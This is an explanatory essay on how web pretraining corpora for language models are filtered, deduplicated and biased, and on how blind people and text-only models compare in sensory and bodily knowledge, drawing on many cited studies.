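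Pages that no person wrote are harder to count. Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied billions of sentences that appear online in more than one language. About 57% of them appeared in at least three languages, and these tended to be poor translations of simple, low-value articles. That figure is a share of sentences with translations, not of the whole web. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that about half of newly published English articles came mainly from language models. The estimate relies on an AI detector, and detectors make mistakes, but if it is even roughly right, a corpus from 2026 contains much more machine-written text than C4 did.

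### From a crawl to a corpus

A saved web page is mostly code, menus and adverts, so developers first have to extract the text. Common Crawl offers ready-made text files, but these still contain a lot of the clutter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by training otherwise identical models on different data. Its main score averages 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Models with 1.4 billion weights scored 20.7 when trained on the ready-made text and 24.1 when trained on text extracted by a stricter program.

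A small classifier then guesses the language of each page. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) built the English corpus described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They had 48% of their documents left after this stage, mainly because the others were in different languages. Developers can build corpora in those languages too, but they may have very little text to work with. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak.

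The next job is to remove copies. Exact copies are easy to find, but many pages differ only in a header or a date. To catch these, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, reduced each document to 112 numbers computed from its five-word sequences. They arranged the numbers in 14 groups of eight and treated two documents as copies if all eight numbers matched in any group. If two documents share a proportion s of their sequences,

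chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This comes to about 5% for documents that share half their sequences, 77% for three-quarters and almost 100% for nine-tenths.

Removing more duplicate text doesn't always produce better models. The FineWeb team first removed copies across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens but hardly improved the models they trained. Only a tenth of one 2013 snapshot survived, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the text the team had removed. The surviving pages had more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Good pages tend to stay online and get copied, so many of the good pages from 2013 also appeared in later snapshots. Removing the older copies left mostly poor pages that appeared only in 2013. The team went back to removing copies only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens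 and produced better models.

Developers also apply simple rules, such as deleting documents that are very short or full of symbols. C4's makers deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. In a bread recipe, that rule would keep "Knead until the dough is smooth." and delete "500 grams of flour". They also dropped any page containing a curly bracket, which removed a lot of computer code. The FineWeb team found that the punctuation rule improved test scores more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of the text, so they replaced it with rules that removed less.

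Filtering also removes some mathematics pages, because a page of sums contains few letters. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relaxed or dropped several common rules and exempted pages about mathematics, science and code. It kept 87% of 39.1 billion documents, whereas the usual rules would have kept 33%.

The last stage is usually a quality filter based on a classifier. DataComp-LM trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of good text. The good examples came from a collection of instructions with answers, mostly written by GPT-4, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The classifier learned which words and pairs of words were typical of the good examples and scored every page, and DataComp-LM kept the top 10%. In effect, the filter keeps pages that resemble a chatbot's answer or a well-liked explanation.

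*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for almost the whole process:

| Stage | Web documents left | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rules and language identification | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
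| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Used in training, after selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

About one crawled document in 80 reached the model, but the other 79 weren't necessarily all bad, because Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly. CuraWeb removed exact copies from its own crawl before applying any quality rules, which cut the total from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

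The share of data removed as duplicates also varies between projects. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) removed 90.2% of its documents at the deduplication stage, while RefinedWeb removed about half of its data. The two projects defined duplicates differently and started from differently prepared text, so the gap is weak evidence of how repetitive the web is.

### How much filtering helps

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers keep the model and the amount of training fixed and change only the text. Most of these experiments use two tests, MMLU and ARC. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, so random guessing would score about 25%. ARC has school science questions.

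The FineWeb team's final corpus had 15 trillion tokens. To make a more educational version, they asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with school-level material in mind. They trained a small classifier to predict the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens. They then compared models trained on the two corpora, and other teams have run similar comparisons:

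| Change in the text | Weights | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu | 1.7 billion | 350 billion | MMLU from 33% to 37%, ARC from 46% to 57% |
| Rules alone to rules and a classifier (DataComp-LM) | 1.4 billion | 29 billion | 22-test score from 27.5 to 30.2 |
| Classifier's good examples from Wikipedia to chatbot answers and Reddit explanations (DataComp-LM) | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 22-test score from 35.7 to 41.0 |
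| FineWeb-Edu to FineWeb-Edu with rebalanced topics and kinds of page (Wettig and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 29 billion | Nine-test average from 54.2% to 56.2% |

Later corpora have added to these gains. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) combined several classifiers and used language models to rewrite some pages. A model with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of its best text scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on the DataComp-LM corpus. The CuraWeb team trained a model with 3 billion weights on about a trillion tokens and reported an average improvement of 1.8% over earlier corpora.

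These results leave little doubt that filtering helps models of this size on these tests, but which filter is best is much less clear. The DataComp-LM team trained models with about 7 billion weights on 280 billion tokens, and the one trained on their own corpus scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that, in a comparison on 350 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, while the DataComp-LM corpus did better on two tests of common sense. The researchers used different models and training procedures, and a small model's MMLU score is often close to what guessing would produce, so a ranking from one experiment may not hold in another.

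DataComp-LM found that human ratings of quality had only limited value for choosing training text. Ranking pages by how other pages link to them, as search engines do, produced worse models than using rules alone.

Most of these models are tiny by current standards. In the DataComp-LM experiments, corpora that did well with small models also did well with models of 7 billion weights, but nobody has published such comparisons for the largest models. Filtering may also do more to reduce the computing needed for training than to raise the limit of what a model can learn. After training on 2.6 trillion tokens, the DataComp-LM team's best model scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, which took 6.6 times as much computing to train, scored 66%.

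### Training on junk

Xing, Hong and colleagues also tested the opposite of filtering in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), giving four finished models further training on posts from the social network X. In one version, the junk was short posts with many likes and replies, and the comparison group was longer posts with few. As the share of junk rose from 0 to 100%, one score on hard ARC questions fell from 74.9% to 57.2%. The models' most common fault was skipping steps in their reasoning. Further training on good text repaired only part of the damage.

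Developers don't train models on popular posts alone, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much harm ordinary web junk does. The junk posts were also shorter, though Xing and colleagues found that a post's popularity predicted the damage better than its length did. The experiment still gives some support to the idea that models learn habits of reasoning from the form of a text as well as facts from its content. For example, someone explaining why a loaf came out dense has to say that the cold kitchen slowed the yeast, which left the crumb dense, whereas a popular joke about the loaf can skip those steps.

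Removing offensive text from training data can make a model's toxicity harder to suppress later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained billion-weight models on C4 mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more toxic before any intervention, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity, more distinct from other concepts. As a result, when the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to steer them away from toxic output, those trained with some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on clean text, and lost less of their general ability.

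This result comes from one small model and one kind of bad text, so it may not apply to spam or false claims. But it shows that removing a kind of text can have drawbacks that tests run right after pretraining don't detect.

### Training on what models wrote

As more of the web comes from language models, more of each new corpus does too. Karpathy sees a danger in how little model output varies, which is hard to notice by reading it. He told Patel that a model's reflection on a book chapter looks fine, but asking for it ten times produces nearly the same answer each time. He also said that ChatGPT has only about three jokes. People's writing is noisier but far more varied, and a model that keeps training on its own output gets much worse.

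Researchers call this model collapse, and the arithmetic behind it is simple. Suppose one bread page in 1,000 describes a rare regional loaf, and a model has learned that proportion perfectly. It writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the loaf is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on those pages, it has a 37% chance of never encountering the loaf. If that happens, neither that model nor any model trained on its output can learn about the loaf. Common loaves appear too often to be lost this way, so rare material disappears first with each generation. Real models lose it faster because they produce typical text even more often than it occurs in their training data, as with the three jokes.

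In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before. Later models produced more repetitive and improbable text. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each round of training, the models degraded much less.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pointed out that the usual experiment throws away the old data in each round, whereas on the real web new pages appear alongside the old ones. In a simple statistical model, the two policies lead to very different errors after n rounds:

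old data replaced: error grows in proportion to n

old data kept: error grows in proportion to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten rounds, the first figure is 10 and the second is about 1.55. The second never goes above 1.65, however many rounds follow. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern. In the bread example, keeping the old pages means the original description of the regional loaf stays in the corpus, however many generated pages are added.

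The wholesale collapse that people sometimes predict would therefore happen only if developers discarded human text, which they have no reason to do. Developers also use generated text deliberately, as in Nemotron-CC, and get better models from it. But they choose what to generate and check the results, which nobody does for the machine-written articles that a crawler happens to collect. A milder version of Karpathy's worry still applies to new subjects, which have no old human pages to preserve. If models write most of what appears about them, the range of views in the corpus may be narrow from the start.

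### What counts as quality

A quality filter removes whatever differs from its examples of good text, and some of that may be valuable. Wettig and colleagues measured how two popular filters changed the mix of pages in their corpus. In this table, 2 means that a kind of page doubled its share and 0.5 means that its share halved:

| Kind of page | FineWeb-Edu filter | DataComp-LM filter |
|---|---|---|
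| Encyclopedia-style article | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Academic writing | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Tutorial | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Personal blog | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Creative writing | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Comment section | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| User review | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter strongly favours finished explanations. It cuts the share of user reviews, where people describe how things feel, taste and break, by nine-tenths, and the share of comment sections, where people argue and correct each other, by half. The DataComp-LM filter increases the share of comments, perhaps because some of its examples of good text came from Reddit. Both filters increase the share of question-and-answer forums. This is encouraging because Stack Exchange pages were unusually influential when researchers traced models' reasoning back to particular documents.

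So a classifier doesn't have to discard disputes and informal talk, but one designed around schoolbooks does. None of the 24 categories separates a first draft from a polished piece, so the table can't show what happens to false starts. They probably score badly under any filter that favors clear explanation. Someone who posts "third loaf, still a brick, starting to think it's not the yeast" records a step in a real diagnosis, but the post doesn't look much like an educational page.

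Losing this material can lower a model's score on HellaSwag, a test in which a model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a description, often of an everyday activity. Wettig and colleagues found that a model trained on text from the FineWeb-Edu filter scored 56.0%, while one trained on a random sample of the same corpus without that filter scored 57.5%. When they kept the filter but set the proportions of topics and kinds of page themselves, with many more tutorials and pages about homes and hobbies, the score rose to 62.5%. The proportions that suited MMLU were quite different and included far more science and academic writing, so the value of a page about home repair as training data depends on the test.

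They also found that much of a quality filter's benefit can come from the mix of subjects and styles it selects, rather than from how it ranks individual pages. When they copied the proportions that the FineWeb-Edu filter produced but picked pages at random within each category, they kept 84% of the filter's average improvement. The figure was only 35% for the DataComp-LM filter, so that filter seems to do more to separate good pages from bad ones on the same subject.

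Filters also affect whose writing gets into a corpus. C4's makers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues used a program that guesses a text's dialect and found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Less than a third of a sample of removed pages were mainly sexual, and the others included pages on medicine, law and politics. The dialect program was trained on tweets and may make mistakes on longer documents, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

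Classifiers can have similar effects without a word list. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to the accuracy of news or to whether books had won literary prizes. In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on pages where website owners describe themselves. They found that some quality filters mainly select certain topics, and that language identification can miss English from some parts of the world.

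Newer filters use different examples of good text, so these exact biases may have changed, but the FineWeb team's own checks suggest that the general problem remains. Models trained on the team's educational corpus were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting Reddit, 4chan and tweets in African American English. Training data filtered this way contains fewer examples of how many people write when they aren't trying to teach anyone.

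Some developers now filter less severely for this reason. The CuraWeb paper argues that relying on a single quality score at every stage repeatedly removes the same rare material. Its method scores each page on several qualities, including writing, logic and knowledge, and balances the scores against variety. The resulting corpus brought the largest gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be credited to the rare pages.

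### Could cleaner data make a small model clever?

Web data are so bad, Karpathy told Patel, that developers have to build enormous models to compress them, and most of that capacity goes to memory instead of thinking. He wants intelligent models to refine the pretraining data until mainly the "cognitive" parts are left. He thinks a model with about a billion weights could then hold a "cognitive core" of general problem-solving procedures. It would reason well, detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. He expected this to take about 20 years, with developers training the small model partly by having it imitate a much larger one. He would still include a basic curriculum of facts, since a model that had to look up everything couldn't think. Patel thought a billion weights might be too many, because small models had caught up with much larger ones so quickly.

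Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, predicts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that the idea is wrong. He accepts that a model that stores less knowledge is cheaper to run, but doubts that knowledge gets in the way of thinking. He expects that a version of himself who was just as clever but knew far less would in practice be "kind of dumb". He also questions whether the junk text is useless. He reasons that stock tickers would be easy to filter out, so if laboratories leave them in, they must be doing some good.

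That last argument is weak. The DataComp-LM team got better models by keeping only 10% of the pages that passed their rules than by keeping 15% or 20%. A simpler reason to keep mediocre pages is that laboratories run out of good ones. FineWeb-Edu has less than a tenth as many tokens as the Llama 3 corpus, and *Olmo 3* notes that repeating documents more than a few times brings rapidly diminishing returns.

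His main objection is stronger. Someone whose loaf has come out dense can look up how temperature affects yeast, but only if it occurs to them that temperature might matter. A model that keeps its facts elsewhere has the same problem, because it needs to know a good deal about bread to ask the right question. But the tracing research partly supports Karpathy, because it linked mathematical answers mainly to documents that explained methods. That suggests reasoning and knowledge can be separated to some extent in mathematics, where a few methods cover many problems. Diagnosing what is wrong with a loaf, a patient or a boiler depends much more on knowing particular facts.

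The filtering experiments can't settle the dispute because their tests measure knowledge and reasoning together, so a higher score on MMLU could come from either. A fairer test would train a small model on text chosen for its reasoning, let it search for facts, and compare it with a much larger model on problems in fields that neither had seen much of. If the small model kept up with the larger one in medicine and cookery as well as in algebra, that would be evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction.

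## Tests of sensory and bodily knowledge in blind people and in models

Even a carefully filtered corpus contains only what people wrote, and people who describe how something looks or feels usually expect their readers to have the same senses. Researchers have studied learners who lack a sense to find out how much about perception language still conveys. These learners include people born blind, who depend on language for what they know about colour, and text-only models, which depend on it for everything.

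### Sorting animals without seeing them

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could teach a blind person what colour is. A blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow, he argued, but wrongly suppose that yellow was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared what 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults knew about how animals look. Participants read animals' names on cards, in Braille or in print. They arranged some animals by size and height, and sorted 30 into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

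For each pair of animals, the researchers worked out how often each group put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. They also asked the sighted participants to label their piles, and scored how brief and uniform the labels were. A higher score means that a feature is easier to put into words:

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
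|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, even though colour was the easiest aspect of appearance to describe. This suggests that they did not learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, since they should then have agreed most about colour.

Blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30% said the same of elephants, while almost all the sighted participants said that both have skin. Fur is a sensible guess for a land mammal. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants picked the parrot. Blind participants were also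 more likely to say that sharks have scales, as most fish do. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference led to the right answer more often than sight did.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. This works badly for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. It also works badly for telling apart animals of the same kind. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people agreed least about how similar two things were when both were birds.

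Another possibility is that people don't mention animals' colours much. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this in 2019. Paik and colleagues later found that writers seldom name the colour of objects that have one typical colour, which gives the idea some indirect support, though they didn't count mentions of shape or texture.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, objected later that year that Kim and colleagues had been too quick to dismiss language. They used word vectors from a simple program that learns by predicting which words occur near one another. They gave the program a version of the blind participants' tasks by measuring, for example, whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". Its answers correlated with people's judgements of shape, texture and colour, though often weakly, and it sorted animals into those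 with scales, skin, fur or feathers better than chance. It had also learned which animals are related. So even if blind people reason from an animal's kind, they could have learned those kinds from the statistics of language.

In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that language is probably an important source of knowledge about appearance, but disagreed about how people use it. On every feature, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the program, which made errors no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Someone who hears that a "florb" is a bird can infer that it has feathers without ever encountering "florb" and "feathers" together.

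The program predicted blind people's colour judgements better than sighted people's. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because blind people's colour piles partly followed the animals' kinds, which language conveys well. If so, language sometimes led both the program and the blind participants to the same wrong answer. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis also argued that what sighted people say doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours, in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (2019).

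Both sides were discussing a program that only tracks which words appear together. A current model can write out that ostriches are birds and that birds have feathers. Intermediate steps like these helped Prystawski and colleagues' small models connect facts they had never seen together. The missing sentence about an ostrich's feathers matters much less for a current model than it did for the 2019 program.

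### Reasoning about colour

In 2021 Kim, Bedny and colleagues tested whether blind people understand how colour works, in addition to knowing particular colours. Blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021). Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society reports that they also made judgements much like sighted people's about completely new objects when they knew only the category. Most also knew that school buses are yellow, which nobody could infer from what a bus is for. Blind people therefore learn some facts about colour from plain descriptions, and can infer others that nobody has described.

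In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4, which they describe as trained only on text, about how many colours an object is likely to have. People rarely write this down. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours would help only one object in each pair do its job.

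Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated with either group's at 0.50 on average. When only the differences within pairs were compared, GPT-4 resembled the blind participants (0.60) more than the sighted ones (0.23, which could be chance).

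Sighted and blind participants also gave different reasons. A sighted participant said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that the books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 said of instruction manuals, "Most I've seen usually have a base color." If the model had learned only from text, it had never seen a manual. It gave the kind of reason sighted people give, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its estimate.

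Blind people are an imperfect stand-in for a text-only model, because they have other senses and a body. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that people can learn size and shape by touch. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people expressed words through silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but about as often for things they could pick up. People in both groups might start a gesture for "banana" by miming peeling one. Blind people have also spent their lives in conversations where they can ask questions. Their success shows how well language can make up for one missing sense in someone who has the others. Colour is the most useful case for thinking about models, since no other sense detects it.

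### Comparing ratings of words

To test models on thousands of words, researchers use sensorimotor norms, which are average ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense and each part of the body. The largest English set, the Lancaster norms, has ratings from 3,500 people for about 40,000 words. Each word gets a score from 0 to 5 for sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, and for action with the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head.

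The simplest comparison takes one scale at a time and checks whether a model ranks the words in the same order as people do. This can miss differences in how the scales combine. Suppose a person and a model rate three words for smell and taste, with these invented scores:

| Word | Person: smell | Person: taste | Model: smell | Model: taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Noodles | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
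| Roses | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The person and the model put the words in the same order for smell, and also for taste, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1 on both scales. Yet the model's pasta is a lot like roses. Representational similarity analysis detects this by treating each word's scores as a point in space and measuring the distances between the points:

distance = √((difference in smell)² + (difference in taste)²)

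| Pair | Person's distance | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.41 | 1 | 4.24 | 2 |
| Pasta and roses | 5.00 | 2 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Noodles and roses | 6.40 | 3 | 6.40 | 3 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of ranks. Two pairs of ranks differ by 1 and the third pair matches, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the rank correlation for three items is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (3 × 8) = 0.5. The model's results agree perfectly with the person's on each scale but only partly on which things are alike.

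### Where older models matched people

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used both methods on about 4,442 words. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini on the 11 Lancaster scales. They also used seven scales from another set of ratings, the Glasgow norms. These measure qualities that aren't tied to a particular sense or body part, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. At first the OpenAI models kept answering that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers changed the question to how strongly "human beings" experience each word.

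For each scale, Xu and colleagues correlated one person's ratings with another's, many times over, to find out how much individuals normally agree. They then did the same with a model in place of one of the people. A model counted as a match if they found no evidence that it agreed with people less than people agreed with one another:

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | All models |
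|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a sense or body part (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

Matching an individual is easier than it sounds because one person's ratings are noisy. A model whose ratings are close to the average of many people can agree with a given person better than another person would, as GPT-4 did for sight, touch, and action with the hands and arms. The researchers also had far fewer pairs of people to compare on the sensory and motor scales, which makes a real shortfall harder to detect. That should have produced more matches on those scales, so the true gap may be larger than it appears in the table.

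The similarity analysis gave broadly the same result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 organised words least like people on the motor scales. On the sensory scales, they were only slightly less like people than on the remaining scales. Google's models did much worse on both the sensory and motor scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement than about sensation, or that understanding movement may depend more on having a body. Their results don't show which explanation is right, but better text could help more if it is the first.

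Piantadosi and Hill's theory of meaning suggested that text-only models would match people better on abstract words than on sensory ones. Xu and colleagues' results support only part of this. Models did worse on questions about a sense or a body part, but overall they did no better on abstract words than on concrete ones.

According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. The models trained on images improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, as Gemini did from PaLM, so the comparison can't show that images caused the improvement. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Hauptman and colleagues also describe a version of GPT-4 from around the same time as text-only, so it isn't clear which models had trained on images. All four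 main models date from 2023 and are very old by current standards.

### The arrangement of colours

Other researchers had already found that text-only models capture much of how sensations relate to one another. Hauptman and colleagues cite several studies in which models reconstructed the similarities between colours, such as red being closer to orange than to green. In one, Abdou and colleagues (2021) looked for this arrangement inside the models. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) found that language models could predict human sensory judgements across six modalities.

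These findings are compatible with Xu and colleagues' results because they concern a different question. People often compare colours in writing, calling a shade "reddish orange" but not "reddish green". They have much less reason to write about how strongly the word "flower" involves the torso. Blind adults also know that red and orange are alike and that both differ from blue. A person can know how colours relate to one another without having seen any of them, but that knowledge isn't enough to recognise one.

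### Newer models, asked and unasked

In May 2026 Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including the leading ones from earlier that year. In one experiment the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76. Two separate groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.87. For some of the models, the correlations on sensation and movement were:

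| Model | Five sensory scales | Self-motion scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 |

Much of the sensory gap that Xu and colleagues found has therefore disappeared in strong models, although the two sets of ratings used different words and questions. Qwen3 8B, a text-only model with just 8 billion weights, did far better on the sensory scales than a version of similar size that also handles images, though the two may differ in other ways. Models are still weak on movement, and larger ones are not reliably better at it. But only one scale measured movement, so the result may partly reflect how models interpreted a single statement.

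Chlapanis and colleagues also gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for the first four properties, situations or associations that came to mind, without saying which kinds of meaning to consider. For "sympathy", the instructions gave the example "hug, friends, joy, sun", four answers that cover a physical action, a social relationship, a feeling and a loose association. A language model then sorted the answers into these four types, and the researchers compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study.

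About a third of people's answers were feelings or other inner states, compared with 13.5% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models gave far more verbal associations than people did. The researchers also checked whether models gave each type of answer to the same words as people did. The highest average correlation for any model was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. On the 93 words used in both experiments, models reached 78% of the agreement possible between people when rating the words, but only 32% when producing their own associations.

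The original participants responded to German words and the models got English translations, which could explain some of the difference. But a second experiment, using different words and categories, gave nearly the same result for abstract words. The models did somewhat better on concrete words, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. Asking for up to 12 properties didn't eliminate the difference. Telling models to draw on moments they had personally experienced made their answers less like people's.

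Later training seems to account for part of the difference. Two models that had only been pretrained gave more human-like answers than their finished versions, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.45 compared with 0.37 and 0.36. The pretrained models needed extra examples to do the task, and these may have influenced their answers. Still, a finished model's preference for verbal associations shouldn't be attributed entirely to what is missing from text.

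Blind people also sometimes know a fact about an object without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants correctly named the colours of fruit and vegetables, but the blind participants didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. People may be able to recall a fact they learned from language when asked, yet not use it when they ordinarily think about the object.

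### Sensory information inside words

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, looked for sensory information in word vectors instead of asking a model for ratings. They used vectors from Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT, three text-trained systems from the 2010s. Using 34,110 words and phrases from the Lancaster norms, they trained a small network to predict the human ratings from a word's vector, then tested it on words it hadn't seen. On ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average squared error was 0.016 with BERT's vectors and 0.028 for guessing the average rating every time.

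The vectors therefore contain a fair amount of information about which senses a word involves, but because the network learned from human ratings, its success doesn't show that BERT would use that information. Errors were smallest for taste and smell, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that text captures these senses well. The errors may also be small because few words have much to do with either sense, so a low guess is usually right.

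Gupta and colleagues then tested invented words, such as "crilollering" and "ancechuttos". They showed 281 students groups of seven words and asked which three related most to a given sense or body part. The students' choices correlated significantly with the network's predictions for six of the 11 scales, most strongly for sensations inside the body (0.73) and hearing (0.69). The correlations were not significant for touch, smell, the mouth, the rest of the head, or the feet and legs.

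"Crilollering" is a made-up word, so the students must have been relying on how it sounded or looked. English has many patterns that link a word's sound or spelling to its meaning, such as the "gl" in "glitter", "gleam" and "glow". People and programs can therefore agree about a made-up word's sensory associations, even though it refers to nothing that either could have experienced.

### Sensory language in stories

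Rating words is an unusual task, so Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) studied fiction in *The Zero Body Problem*. They compared human and model responses to 1,000 story prompts from a Reddit forum, using one human story per prompt and stories from 19 models. They scored each story using the Lancaster norms and a list of concreteness ratings for words, giving more weight to rarer words. Each model differed significantly from the human writers on at least ten of the 12 measures, though the differences were fairly small.

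Most models from the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen families used less sensory language than people did, but Google's Gemini models used more. One Gemini story opens with "The chipped ceramic mug warmed my hands." If the main cause were sensory experience missing from the training text, it would be surprising for one family to use more sensory language than people do.

Hicke and colleagues found a more likely cause in how developers train models after pretraining. They examined a public dataset of about 45,000 pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the reply they preferred. The rejected replies used more sensory language on most measures. In most model families that underused sensory language, the models tended to avoid the kinds that were most common in the rejected replies. This is only a correlation, and the Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. But the researchers could also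 use the internal activity of five models, most of them small and old, to partly predict how much sensory language a passage contained, so those models could register such language whether or not they would have used it.

The scoring counts the sensory words in a story but doesn't measure whether they make sense, so a story that described bread dough as ringing like a bell and tasting of thunder would score very well.

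### Knowing about roses or knowing how people talk

Sensorimotor norms record how strongly people experience something through a sense, but not what the experience is like. Silk and sandpaper could both have a high touch rating of 4.5, so a model could match every human rating without being tested on which is rougher. Any model can answer that question, because people have written about it so often, but how silk feels when it catches on dry skin is harder to learn from text and harder to test.

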